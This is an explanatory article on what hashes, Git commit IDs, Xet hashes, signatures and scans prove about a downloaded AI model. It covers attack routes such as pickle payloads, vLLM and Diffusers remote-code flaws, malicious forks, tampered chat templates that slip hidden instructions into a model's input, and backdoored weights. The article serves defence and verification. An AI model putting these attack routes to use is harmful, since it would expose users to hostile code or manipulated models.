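# What hashes, signatures, provenance records and scans prove about a downloaded AI model

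## What a model download contains and what one may want to know about it

An openly released AI model comes as a set of files, called the model artifact. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers that were adjusted in training and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Smaller files hold what a program needs to load and use the weights. Anyone with all the files can run the model on their own hardware. Most people download them from a hub, a service that hosts and distributes models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five hubs, the largest of which was Hugging Face, with 2,107,935 model repositories.

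Suppose a user wants to run an openly released language model on a laptop. The developer's files need more memory than the laptop has, so the user picks a 4-bit copy in GGUF format, which a third party made by storing the weights at lower precision. Near the file, the hub's pages show a commit ID (a string that identifies one saved state of the repository), a SHA-256 value (a short fingerprint of the file's bytes), the word "verified" and a notice that a malware scan found nothing. On Hugging Face, for example, the file listing for Rocketknight1's small test repository *multi_template_test* shows the ID ec2742c with "verified" right beside it. Even together, the four items don't establish that the model is safe, though a hurried user will read them that way.

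### The files in a repository

A developer's repository for a language model usually contains most of the following.

| Files | Contents | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| `model-00001-of-00006.safetensors` and its siblings | Weights, in several shards | Run no code; the numbers shape the model's behaviour |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | A list of which weight sits in which shard | Passive |
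| `pytorch_model.bin`, mostly in older repositories | Weights in pickle format | Can run code on loading |
| `config.json` | Number of layers, vocabulary size, number format | Passive by design, but can point a loader to code |
| `tokenizer.json`, `merges.txt` | Rules for cutting text into the units a model reads | Passive, but an edit changes the model's input |
| `chat_template.jinja` | A small program that lays out the conversation | Runs before each reply and changes the model's input |
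| `modeling_*.py`, `tokenization_*.py`, `configuration_*.py` | Custom Python code | Runs with the user's own privileges, if the user allows it |
| `README.md` | A description for people | Passive, though readers copy commands from it |

Python files carry the most obvious risk. A developer who invents a new kind of layer cannot describe it in a settings file, so the code that defines it has to be distributed with the weights. Transformers, Hugging Face's loading library, runs such code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code`, which Hugging Face documents as off by default. With the option on, the code can do anything the user's account can do. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total, and text-generation models made up 64.4% of those. A loader could reach only 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files they collected across the five hubs.

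Whether a configuration file can cause code to run depends on the program that reads it. No loader executes `config.json` as a program, but an entry in it can name a program for the loader to fetch. NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail*, a record in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a case in vLLM, a program for serving language models. When vLLM met an entry called `auto_map`, one of its configuration classes downloaded and ran the Python code that the entry pointed to, even if the caller had explicitly disabled remote code. An attacker could therefore publish a harmless-looking repository whose configuration pointed to a second, malicious one. Version 0.11.1 fixed this flaw, but OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* describes two other places where vLLM's own code overrode the user's decision to disable remote code.

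Hostile configurations seem to be rare. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, ran keyword rules over 150,000 repositories and flagged 35,761 for suspicious references to other repositories, with smaller numbers for file paths and web addresses. They then ran a tool based on a language model on 1,000 of the flagged repositories, checked the results by hand, and confirmed two as malicious.

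Users seldom see chat templates. A chat model reads one continuous text. The template, written in a small language called Jinja, builds that text from the messages so far and marks where each speaker begins and ends. It also has to fit in tool descriptions, tool calls, images and reasoning. NobodyWho, which develops a program for running models locally, warns in *What's in a GGUF* that this makes templates much more complicated. In Transformers, the template is a text file that anyone can edit directly, as Hugging Face points out. A dishonest editor can use it to give the model instructions that never appear in the chat window.

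### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Pickle is Python's own method of saving objects to disk, and it was long the default for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. A pickle file is a series of instructions that Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Some instructions import a Python function by name, and another, `REDUCE`, calls the function with arguments from the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates the danger with a harmless example that adds a call to `exec`, which runs text as Python code, to a pickled sentence. Loading the altered file prints a taunt and then returns the original sentence, so the recipient would not have noticed a payload that ran silently.

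Hugging Face designed safetensors to remove that possibility. According to Hugging Face, a file begins with 8 bytes that give the length N of a header, followed by N bytes of structured text and then the raw numbers of the tensors, the arrays that make up the weights. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that the format has no executable content, so loading a file cannot run arbitrary code. An outside audit broadly supports this. *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, published by EleutherAI, one of the three organisations behind the audit, reports some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. The auditors' own list, in Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), does include one route to code execution, in the utility that converts PyTorch files to safetensors, presumably because a converter has to open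 the pickle first. Transformers now loads safetensors files whenever a repository has them, as Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains. The format protects only the loading step, and a safetensors file can still contain weights that make a model misbehave.

GGUF is a file format for people who run models on their own computers, mostly through llama.cpp and programs built on it. According to the specification in Debian's *gguf.md*, a GGUF file is meant to work without any other files. It opens with the letters GGUF, a version number and two counts, followed by a table of metadata, a table of tensors, padding and the weights. Because the metadata can include the model's settings, tokenizer and chat template, one GGUF file can replace most of the files in the repository listed above. The metadata also has fields for the source, the parent model, the training datasets and the person who quantized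 the model. Whoever makes the file fills these in, and nothing in the format verifies them.

GGUF files give hostile code less opportunity to run than pickle files do. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, notes that C++ programs such as llama.cpp run the chat template in a restricted engine with no Python behind it, which blocks the usual ways of reaching the operating system. These programs also read only the byte ranges that the header points to, so a GGUF file with extra bytes after its last tensor still loads normally. The safetensors loader rejects files with such extra bytes.

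### From the developer to the user's disk

The user's 4-bit file has a longer history than the hub page shows. The developer first uploads the full-precision weights. An attacker can interfere with the upload in transit, break into the hub, or steal the developer's login and replace the files under the developer's name. Insiders can also do damage before the upload. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance.

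A third party then downloads the weights and converts them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe how this works for the common GGUF types. The software divides the weights into small blocks and finds a scale for each block. It replaces every weight with a short integer code, so that

weight ≈ scale × code,

in some types with an added minimum value per block. A 4-bit code can take 16 values, and two codes fit into a byte. The developer's weights are only one of the ingredients. The publisher also chooses a recipe (which tensors get which precision), often supplies statistics gathered by running the model on sample text, adds the tokenizer, template and metadata, and uses a particular build of the conversion software.

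This step gives a dishonest party the most opportunity to tamper, because the publisher legitimately rewrites nearly everything and the user expects the result to differ from the original. Siddiq and colleagues describe a related attack, the malicious fork, in which someone copies a good model, adds hostile code and offers it as an improved version. Most local users also get their models through third-party conversion. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found that the 198 containing a GGUF weight file came from 61 publishers. One of these publishers, bartowski, offers 23 quantized versions of one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B.

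The file may pass from the hub to a mirror, a server that keeps copies of files from elsewhere. Whoever controls a mirror can serve an altered file while the original on the hub stays unchanged. Mirrors can be large. When the hub OpenCSG introduced a feature for mirroring other hubs in 2024, the number of new repositories with custom code reached 3,863 in one month, a jump that Siddiq and colleagues attribute to bulk copying.

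The last place an attacker can tamper with a model is the user's own disk. Programs that load models keep downloaded files in a cache, and an attacker who changes a cached file needs no further network access, because the next load uses the changed version. Gan and Ghodsi therefore argue for checking the model before every use, ideally each time it loads. These checks can be slow. Hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and is small by present standards, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor.

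Files can also change legitimately between downloads. Users who don't specify a revision get whatever is on the "main" branch at the time, which may differ from what a colleague reviewed a week earlier. For models with custom code, Hugging Face advises users to specify a fixed commit.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and returns a value of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the input is a one-line text or a 40-gigabyte weight file. In the classic construction, which Gan and Ghodsi outline, the function pads the data to a multiple of a fixed block size and processes the blocks in order, mixing each one with the result so far. The final result is the digest. Changing a single bit anywhere in the file produces a completely different digest.

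Since digests are shorter than most files, some different files must have the same digest. Security depends on nobody being able to find such files, and cryptographers distinguish two versions of the problem of finding them. H denotes the hash function.

- Collision resistance means that it is infeasible to find any two different files x and y with H(x) = H(y).
- Second-preimage resistance means that, given a particular file x, it is infeasible to find a different file y with H(y) = H(x).

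The property a user needs from a hash function depends on who the attacker is. Someone who wants to replace a file that an honest developer has already published must match its digest, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts by trial and error with SHA-256. A user who distrusts the publisher needs collision resistance, because a dishonest publisher can prepare a harmless file for reviewers and a malicious one for later, and can use any such pair that shares a digest. Among k trial files there are about k²/2 pairs, so a match becomes likely at around k = 2¹²⁸. That many attempts is still far out of reach, but collisions are easier to find than a match for a given digest, and hash functions tend to lose collision resistance first.

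A digest is useful only in comparison with another one, and the reference value has to come from somewhere the attacker could not change as well. Signatures ease this problem. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and hands out the public one. To sign a file, the signer computes its digest and combines the digest with the private key:

s = Sign(private key, H(file)).

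Anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(file), s) to check whether the signature s is valid for the file. Producing a valid s without the private key is infeasible, so the reference value can now be sent over an untrusted route, provided that the user has the right public key. A valid signature links the file to a key, but linking the key to a person or company takes further evidence, and a thief who copies the private key can also make valid signatures.

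An attestation is a signed statement that contains more information about a file than its digest alone. For example, a publisher might state that the file with digest D came from quantizing the file with digest E, using a named version of llama.cpp. Gan and Ghodsi adopt their layout from Sigstore, a framework for signing software. The innermost part lists the files and their digests, an envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds the public key or certificates needed to check the signature. The verifier recomputes the file's digest, looks for it in the statement, and checks the signature over the whole statement. Success shows that the holder of the key made this statement about this file, but the holder may have been mistaken or lying.

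### Six questions about one download

The user of the 4-bit copy may want to know six things, and answering one does little to answer the others. For example, a developer's genuine, signed file may be a pickle that runs code, and a safetensors file that loads without problems may hold weights that someone has tampered with.

1. Are these the intended bytes? For a converted copy, "intended" needs a name attached: the publisher's intended bytes are never the developer's.
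2. Who vouched for them? The original developer may not know that the copy exists.
3. What process produced them? An answer would cover the source weights, the recipe, the sample text and the software build.
4. Can loading them run hostile code? This depends on the format and on the loading program together, as the vLLM cases show.
5. How does the model behave? The hard part is its behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. A model may contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input.
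6. What data did the developer train it on? The datasets field in a GGUF file may offer a list, but the person who made the file wrote that list and may have had no part in the training.

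## Object IDs and hashes: whether two files are the same

Suppose a developer prints the SHA-256 digest of a weight file in a paper, and a user later downloads the file from a mirror that neither of them controls. The user runs the standard program `sha256sum` on the download. If the 64 digits it prints match those in the paper, the download is bit-for-bit identical to the developer's file. The user does not need to trust the mirror, the networks in between or the disk that held the file, because nobody can feasibly alter the file without changing its digest.

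Few security checks give such a definite answer for so little work. The user needs no account or permission and can repeat the check years later, offline. Two colleagues can find out whether they have the same 40-gigabyte file by exchanging one line of text. A review of one copy for hostile code also applies to every other file with the same digest. Developers of Git, the version-control program that hubs such as Hugging Face use for their repositories, give a similar reason for wanting a secure hash function, which is that people can share a short string outside the program and rely on it to refer to the same stored content.

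A mismatch is harder to interpret because you can't tell from the digest alone whether it came from an attack or a corrected typo in the metadata. Saving the same weights again with the header entries in a different order also changes the digest, although the model behaves exactly as before.

The user also has to compare values of the same kind, because a hub may show several long strings for one file, each computed differently.

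### How Git computes its IDs

Git stores every file, folder listing and saved state of a repository as an object. It hashes each object and uses the result as the object's ID. By default it uses SHA-1, an older hash function with a 160-bit output, usually written as 40 hexadecimal digits.

The contents of a file become an object called a blob. Before hashing the contents, Git puts a short header in front of them, which consists of the object's type, a space, the length in bytes and a null byte (a byte with the value zero):

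blob ID = SHA-1("blob" + space + length + null byte + contents)

Git's manual calculates the blob ID of the 16-byte text "what is up, doc?". Git puts "blob 16" and a null byte in front of the text, and the SHA-1 hash of the result is bd9dbf5aae1a3862dd1526723246b20206e5fc37. Running `sha1sum` on the same text gives a different value because that program hashes the 16 bytes without a header. A file's blob ID therefore doesn't match its plain SHA-1 or SHA-256 digest, even when nobody has changed the file. The command `git hash-object` adds the header and produces the blob ID.

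Git stores file names in trees, which are objects that correspond to folders, and not in blobs. Each entry in a tree has a name, a mode (which marks, for example, an ordinary file, an executable file or a link) and the ID of a blob or another tree. Renaming `config.json` therefore changes the tree's ID but not the blob's. Editing a file changes the ID of its folder's tree and of every tree above it.

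A commit is a short text that records one saved state. It contains the ID of the top tree, the IDs of any commits directly before it, the names and e-mail addresses of the author and the committer, the time, and a message. The commit ID is the hash of this text, again with a header.

A commit's text includes a time and a name, so the same files can have many commit IDs. Git's manual notes that readers who repeat its examples will get the same tree IDs as the printed ones but different commit IDs. Different commit IDs are therefore not evidence of different files, but a user can compare the files in two repositories by their tree IDs or file digests. Barring a SHA-1 collision, two repositories at the same full commit ID contain the same files under the same names, with the same recorded history.

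### From the commit ID to the weights

Git works well for source code but badly for model weights. As *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* explains, a small edit to a large binary file often forces Git to store and transfer almost the whole file again. The Git LFS (Large File Storage) extension deals with this by moving large files to a separate store and leaving a pointer file in the repository. The pointer file is a few lines of text containing a format version and the real file's SHA-256 digest and size in bytes.

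Hugging Face acquired XetHub in August 2024 to replace Git LFS on its hub. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, a Xet pointer contains the same information as a Git LFS pointer, plus a Xet hash.

The commit ID reaches the weights through a chain of references:

commit ID → tree ID → blob ID of the pointer file → SHA-256 of the weights

If an attacker changes a single weight, the file no longer matches the SHA-256 digest in its pointer file. The attacker can update the pointer file to match, but this changes its blob ID, which changes the tree ID, which changes the commit ID. A commit ID therefore covers the weights even though Git hashes only their pointer file. It also covers everything else in that version of the repository, including the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and any Python code. This makes it more useful than a digest of one weight file when a model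 comes as a dozen files.

A commit ID covers only the contents of its own repository. If a configuration file directs the loader to code in a second repository, as in the vLLM case, the commit ID fixes the reference but not the code it points to, unless the reference includes a commit ID for that repository. The commit ID also doesn't cover the software that runs the model or what the hub displays about the model, such as a scan result.

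A user who gets a full commit ID from an independent source can check the whole chain from that ID to the weight files. The user first clones the repository with Git, leaving the large files as pointers. Git computes the ID of each object it receives, so a host cannot substitute altered objects under the old IDs. The user then hashes the weight files and compares the results with the pointers. Most people instead download through a browser or a loading library. They receive only the files, and rely on the hub to send the ones from the commit they requested.

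### One small file with three different strings

The Hugging Face page for *model.safetensors*, a 440-byte file in the user KGolden's *example* repository, displays three identifiers.

| Label | Value (shortened where marked) | What the software hashed |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 619cca2 | The commit text, with SHA-1; the page gives the first 7 of 40 digits |
| Xet hash | 27dbb85e…dd0dd025 | The hashes of the file's chunks |
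| SHA256 | eb06f96e…18f39580 | The 440 bytes of the file |

The commit ID, the Xet hash and the SHA-256 can all be correct at once, but `sha256sum` should reproduce only the SHA-256. The Xet hash is the easiest to confuse with it because it also has 64 digits, and a user who compares the two will conclude that an intact download is corrupt. The word "verified" next to the commit ID refers to a signature on the commit, not to this comparison. If KGolden edited the README, the repository would get a new commit ID, while the other two values would stay the same.

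The short commit ID is convenient but not secure. Its seven hexadecimal digits (28 bits) allow only about 268 million values. An attacker who wants a malicious commit whose ID begins with 619cca2 can keep changing the commit message until the ID matches, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Anyone recording a commit ID for later comparison should record all 40 digits.

### Xet hashes, ETags and container digests

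Xet was built to save storage. Its software cuts a file into chunks of about 64 KiB (minimum 8 KiB, maximum 128 KiB), so a 1 GB file has around 16,000 chunks. The file's contents determine where the cuts fall. If someone inserts a few bytes near the beginning, only the nearby cuts move, and the hub can reuse its stored copies of the other chunks. If the cuts were at fixed intervals, every chunk after the insertion would be new.

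The software then hashes each chunk with BLAKE3, a newer hash function than SHA-256 with output of the same length. Hugging Face's *Hashing* specifies a variant that also takes a key. Hugging Face publishes the key, so it keeps nothing secret, but because of it an ordinary BLAKE3 program gives different values. The software then builds a hash tree. It hashes groups of chunk hashes together, then hashes the results, until one value is left, and derives the file's Xet hash from that value. A downloading program can therefore check each piece without waiting for the whole file. Even the 440-byte example, which fits into a single chunk, has a Xet hash that no general-purpose tool will reproduce.

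Users can recompute a Xet hash with the right software. Hugging Face's *Xet Protocol Specification* requires independent implementations to produce the same hashes, and IETF's *XET* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes the default algorithms. But SHA-256 is more practical for comparing a file's hash with one from outside the hub, because nearly every operating system includes a tool for it.

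Download programs also handle ETags, which are labels a web server can attach to files so that a program can later check whether its stored copy is current. Web standards let the server choose the label, which may be a SHA-256 digest, a blob ID, a value computed from the parts of an upload, or an arbitrary version number. A user can recompute an ETag only if the operator has disclosed the method, and an unchanged ETag shows only that the server has not issued a new one.

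Companies that run models on servers often package them in container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. An image's digest is normally the SHA-256 hash of its manifest, which lists the digests of the archives that make up the image. Anyone with the manifest and the archives can recompute these digests. But an archive can hold many files, so the manifest usually doesn't include the weight file's own digest. To compare the weights with a developer's published digest, the user has to unpack the archive and hash the weight file separately.

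### What it costs to break SHA-1

Every link in the chain from commit to weights except the last uses SHA-1, which is no longer collision resistant. In 2017 Stevens, Karpman and colleagues produced two PDF documents with different visible contents and the same SHA-1 digest. The attack took about 2⁶³ SHA-1 computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on one processor plus about 100 years on one graphics card. They estimated that a search by trial and error would take 12 million graphics-card years. SecurityWeek reported that the more expensive of the attack's two phases would cost roughly $560,000 on Amazon's cloud, or $110,000 for an attacker willing to wait for spare capacity.

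Three years later Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, brought the price of such a collision down to $11,000. They also carried out a more dangerous attack, a chosen-prefix collision. In the 2017 attack the two files begin with the same data and differ only from a certain point on. In a chosen-prefix collision the attacker starts with any two beginnings P and P′, which may have nothing in common, and computes endings M and M′ such that

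H(P followed by M) = H(P′ followed by M′).

The SHA-1 attack would cost an estimated $45,000, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *New SHA-1 Attack* (2020). The researchers' own run used 900 graphics cards for two months and cost $75,000, because card prices were higher at the time and they wasted some time in preparation.

No published collision attack on the full SHA-256 function beats trial and error. The last column below uses the 2020 price per computation to estimate the cost of the searches that nobody has carried out. These figures are rough because they assume a SHA-256 computation costs no more than a SHA-1 computation.

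| Goal | Computations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 collision, by the 2020 method | 2^61.2 | $11,000 |
| SHA-1 chosen-prefix collision, by the 2020 method | 2^63.4 | $45,000 |
| SHA-256 collision, by trial and error | 2^128 | More than $10²⁴ |
| SHA-1 second preimage, by trial and error | 2^160 | More than $10³³ |

The bottom row matters most to a user who trusts the developer but not the mirror. All the attacks on SHA-1 so far produce collisions, but replacing an honest developer's file requires a second preimage, and nobody has published a practical way to find one. A full commit ID from an honest developer is therefore still good evidence against a dishonest mirror.

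A dishonest publisher needs only a collision, so making two files with the same blob ID would cost about as much as a car. Git's header doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can include it when computing the collision. The attack is limited for models because the weights have their own SHA-256 digests, so the attacker would have to target something that Git hashes directly, such as a small file or a pointer. A collision also leaves random-looking bytes in both files, which would be easy to hide in a binary file but conspicuous in a pointer of a few lines.

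Since version 2.13.0, Git has used a hardened form of SHA-1 that detects signs of known collision attacks in its input. *We Have Broken SHA-1 in Practice* explains that the hardened function produces the usual hash for ordinary files but a different, unpredictable hash for each file in a colliding pair, so the two no longer match. This protects against known attack techniques, but Git's developers still call SHA-1 weak.

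The lasting fix is to replace SHA-1 with SHA-256, which the Git project chose in late 2018. The project plans to make SHA-256 the default for new repositories in Git 3.0, provided that hosting services and other software support it. Git 3.0 has no release date, and its list of changes includes no plan to withdraw SHA-1. DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon* confirmed in September 2026 that Git still used SHA-1 by default. Converting a repository changes all its object IDs, since trees and commits contain the IDs of other objects, and anyone who recorded an old commit ID will need a table to translate it.

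### Branches, fixed commits and the Diffusers flaws

A program that downloads a model specifies a revision, which can be a full commit ID, a branch or a tag. Specifying a full commit ID, known as pinning, gets the same state of the repository each time. A branch such as "main" refers to whichever commit the owner added last. Tags often look like version numbers, but owners can move them to different commits too.

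If a user downloads a model by branch name, the files can change during the download. According to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, which is based on a reading of the code, the function that downloads a complete repository looks up the branch's commit once and takes every file from that commit. When Transformers fetches files one at a time, it uses the commit to search the local cache, but its requests to the hub can still contain the branch name. If the owner updates "main" between two such requests, the user may get a configuration from one commit and weights from another.

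An attacker can exploit the same gap. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) examined Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, which has about 7 million downloads a month. Like Transformers, Diffusers is supposed to run custom code from a repository only with the user's permission. It checked for such code at one stage of loading and imported it at a later one, so code could run without permission whenever the two stages used different information.

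In CVE-2026-45804, the repository could change between the check and the download. Diffusers first requested the configuration file and checked it, then requested the rest of the repository separately. If the user had not specified a commit, each request looked up the newest commit on the default branch. A publisher could therefore replace a harmless configuration with a malicious one after the check.

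The gap lasted only about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests, so an attacker could not realistically target a particular user. But the owner of a popular repository could briefly make the change, undo it and repeat this many times, catching some of the people downloading. The attack worked only on a fresh download, because Diffusers skipped the later request if it already had all the files. The official record, CVE's *Diffusers* (2026), rates the attack's complexity as high and the flaw's severity as 7.5 out of 10.

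Pinning stops this attack, since both requests then refer to the same commit. It would have helped much less with the other flaws. In CVE-2026-44827, the check and the loader used different rules for recognising custom code, so the malicious file could stay in the repository permanently and a pinned copy would include it. CVE-2026-44513 covers several cases in which Diffusers took code from a second repository or a local folder, and the check either covered the wrong location or didn't run. Both CVEs have a severity score of 8.8.

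Hugging Face fixed all three in Diffusers 0.38.0, around the start of May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reports that the check now runs when the code is loaded. The maintainers advised people who could not update at once to use only sources they had audited and to search local folders for unexpected Python files (The Hacker News, 2026).

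Zaban and Shani found a related weakness in Transformers. After a user agreed to run a repository's custom code, some loading routines looked up the branch again and could fetch newer code than the user had approved. Transformers printed a warning that recommended pinning a revision, then ran the new code.

So pinning is most useful when combined with a review. Someone inspects the files at one commit and records the full ID, and everyone else loads exactly that commit. Pinning also keeps out corrections, so someone has to decide when to move to a newer commit. If the owner deletes the pinned commit, the download fails, which is much easier to notice than a silent change.

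### Where the reference value comes from

A digest contains no information about who made a file. Anyone can compute a correct SHA-256 for a malicious model and publish it. A commit includes an author's name and e-mail address, but Git copies them from the settings on the committer's computer, where the committer can enter any name. You need a signature to connect the files to a person or company, for instance on a manifest that lists the digest of every file.

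Many users check a downloaded file against a digest on the same page that offers the download. This check can detect accidental damage, such as from an interrupted transfer or a failing disk. A dishonest host, or an intruder like the ones who got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, can defeat it if they can alter both the file and the page, because they can post a digest that matches the altered file. A commit ID copied from the page has the same weakness.

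A digest from the hub becomes more useful once the user has saved it somewhere else. If the host later replaces the file, a new download won't match the saved digest. Users can also compare digests to detect a host that sends a different version to selected people. Neither method helps if everyone received the same altered file from the start.

To rule that out, the user needs a reference value that the attacker couldn't have changed. It might come from the developer's own website, a printed paper or a colleague's older copy, but not from a second site that automatically copies its digests from the hub. There may be no such value for the 4-bit GGUF copy on the user's laptop. The developer's digests don't apply to it, and the third party who made it may have published its digest only on the hub.

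## Signatures: who vouched for the files

Without signatures, a developer who publishes ten models a year, each with a dozen files, would have to get more than a hundred digests to every user by a route that no attacker controls. If the developer signs the list of digests, users need to get only the developer's public key or signing name that way, and the list can be downloaded with the files.

People who promote model signing make similar claims for it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), for example, promises recipients that the expected source published the model and that nobody has tampered with it since. The assurance is the same whether the files come from a hub, a mirror or a colleague's memory stick. A dishonest mirror can refuse to deliver a signed model, but it can't change one without the user being able to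 tell.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) wants developers to sign a model during training and recipients to check the signature each time they use the model, including when it is uploaded to a hub, chosen for an application or used to build another model. It wants this because the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. Google (2025) mapped the points at which an attacker could compromise a model on its way to users, and argues that signing would prevent most of these attacks.

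### What the signature file contains

OpenSSF's format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), dates from June 2025. It puts all the signing information in one extra file, usually named `model.sig`, and leaves the model's own files unchanged. An open-source program called `model_signing` makes and checks these files. It works in five steps.

1. **Hash each file.** The program computes a digest for every file in the model's folder. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) names SHA-256 and BLAKE2 as the available hash functions. The program can also cut a large file into shards and hash each one separately.
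2. **Build the manifest.** It lists the path of each file next to its digest.
3. **Wrap the manifest in a statement.** The layout comes from in-toto, a framework for attestations. The statement contains the list of files, a label that marks it as a model signature, and space for further claims.
4. **Sign the statement and put both in an envelope.** The envelope format, DSSE, keeps the statement and its signature in a single file, so that they can't become separated.
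5. **Store the envelope as a Sigstore bundle.** The bundle adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates.

For a model with three files, the signed content amounts to this:

statement = { (`config.json`, H₁), (`tokenizer.json`, H₂), (`model.safetensors`, H₃) }

s = Sign(private key, statement)

The developer could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat points out that users could then mix files that don't belong together. Someone could combine this year's weights with last year's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. An OMS signature covers the files as a set. Signing a single archive of the whole model would also work, but a user who needed only one file would have to download and hash everything. With a manifest, a developer who corrects a typo in `config.json` has to rehash only that file and sign the new manifest.

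A signature file is structured text, and anyone can decode the statement inside to read the list of files it covers. This is worth doing at least once per model, because the signature doesn't protect files that aren't on the list.

### How a verifier checks it

The verifier starts with the signature file and the downloaded folder, and has to answer several questions.

- Is the signature valid for this statement under this public key?
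- If the key comes with a certificate, did an authority that the user accepts issue the certificate?
- Does the key or certificate belong to the signer the user expected?
- Does the folder match the signed list?

To answer the last question, the program hashes the files again and builds its own manifest. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), it then compares this manifest with the signed one, and any difference counts as a failure. A changed file has a different digest, and a missing or extra file appears in only one of the manifests.

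Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's small Granite 3.2 model, confirmed that the check succeeded, then deleted `config.json` and ran the check again. The program reported a "Signature mismatch". That wording is a little misleading, because the signature on the original list was still valid and only the folder had changed.

Extra files are just as important. Suppose an attacker leaves the signed files alone and adds a `chat_template.jinja` to a model that had none. A loading program might use the new template to build the model's input. If the verifier checked only the files on the list, the attack would succeed.

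The user has to specify whose signature to expect. A Sigstore bundle can include a public key, but a program that accepted that key without checking whose it was would approve anyone's signature, because an attacker could alter the model, re-sign it and include their own key. Sigstore therefore makes users choose a verification method and sets no default, on the grounds that no sensible default exists.

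The program that checks the signature also has to be genuine, since a fake one could report success every time. NVIDIA recommends comparing the program's package with an expected SHA-256 digest when installing it.

### Signing without a long-lived key

With an ordinary key pair, the signer has to keep the private key safe for years, but people lose them, leave them on shared servers or forget who has a copy. Sigstore offers keyless signing, which still uses a key, but only briefly.

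1. The signing program creates a new key pair.
2. The signer logs in to an existing account, for example with Google, GitHub or Microsoft. The login provider issues a token, a short signed message that confirms who has logged in.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, accepts the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the signer's identity. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model.
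4. The program signs the statement.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and the certificate. The log is append-only, so new entries can't replace old ones.

The bundle then contains the certificate, the time of the log entry and a proof that the entry is in the log. The signature remains usable after the certificate expires because the proof lets a verifier see that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. The signer no longer needs the private key and so has nothing to guard.

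A company can have an automated workflow, rather than a person, sign each model at the end of training. With GitHub Actions, for example, the signing identity specifies a workflow file in a particular repository and branch. A user who accepts only that identity will reject even a model that one of the company's own employees signed by hand.

OMS also accepts ordinary keys and certificates, including keys in hardware devices that never release them.

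| Method | What the signer must protect | What the user needs to know beforehand | Public record of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key pair | The private key, for as long as it is in use | The public key | None |
| Certificate from an authority | The private key, for as long as it is in use | The authority's root certificate and the expected name | None |
| Keyless signing | The login account or the workflow | The expected identity and login provider | The transparency log |

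With keyless signing, the user no longer has to find the right public key, but relies instead on the login provider, Fulcio and Rekor. Anyone who takes over the signer's account can also sign as the signer.

The log cannot prevent a rogue insider from signing a model as if the company had released it, though Sigstore argues that it does. It makes the signature discoverable, and someone at the company then has to find it. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for their own identity, and in October 2025 it was still developing a program to do this for them. An ordinary verifier learns only that a log entry exists, and cannot tell whether the real owner of the identity has noticed it.

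A public log also reveals who signs what and when. Companies that don't want this can run a private Sigstore instance, which gives outsiders less to inspect.

### IBM's Granite command, option by option

IBM signs models in its Granite family and publishes instructions for checking them. The user first has to download the real weight files with Git LFS, because the program would otherwise hash the small pointer files in their place and report a mismatch. The user then runs `python -m model_signing verify sigstore` with the following options.

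| Option | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `--signature model.sig` | Read the signature from this file |
| `--ignore-paths .git` | Leave out the folder in which Git keeps its own data |
| `--ignore-paths .gitattributes` | Leave out a Git settings file |
| `--identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com` | Accept only this signer |
| `--identity_provider`, followed by the address of IBM's login service | Accept only identities that this service has confirmed |
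| `.` | Check the current folder |

The most important option is `--identity`, which specifies whose signature to accept. If the program accepted any signer, an attacker could change the Granite weights, sign the changed model with a free e-mail account and replace `model.sig`. The signature would be valid, the certificate and log entry would be genuine, and every digest would match, but the check would establish only that somebody had signed the files.

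The identity provider also matters, because an e-mail address in a certificate is only as reliable as the service that confirmed it. A careless provider might let a stranger register `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` without proving ownership, so the command accepts only IBM's provider.

Ignoring Git's own files is reasonable, since a model loader doesn't use them and they differ between copies. But the signature check won't detect changes to ignored files, so each addition to the ignore list needs thought. If a signer and a verifier both ignored the chat template, anyone handling the files in between could rewrite it and the check would still succeed. The check would also miss new files added to an ignored folder.

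The command doesn't name a particular model or version. If IBM signs several releases with the same identity, a dishonest mirror could deliver an older release with that release's genuine signature, and the check would pass. To rule this out, the user has to compare the digests in the statement with those of the intended release. The final dot limits the check to the current folder, so the check doesn't cover the model if a loading library takes it from a cache elsewhere.

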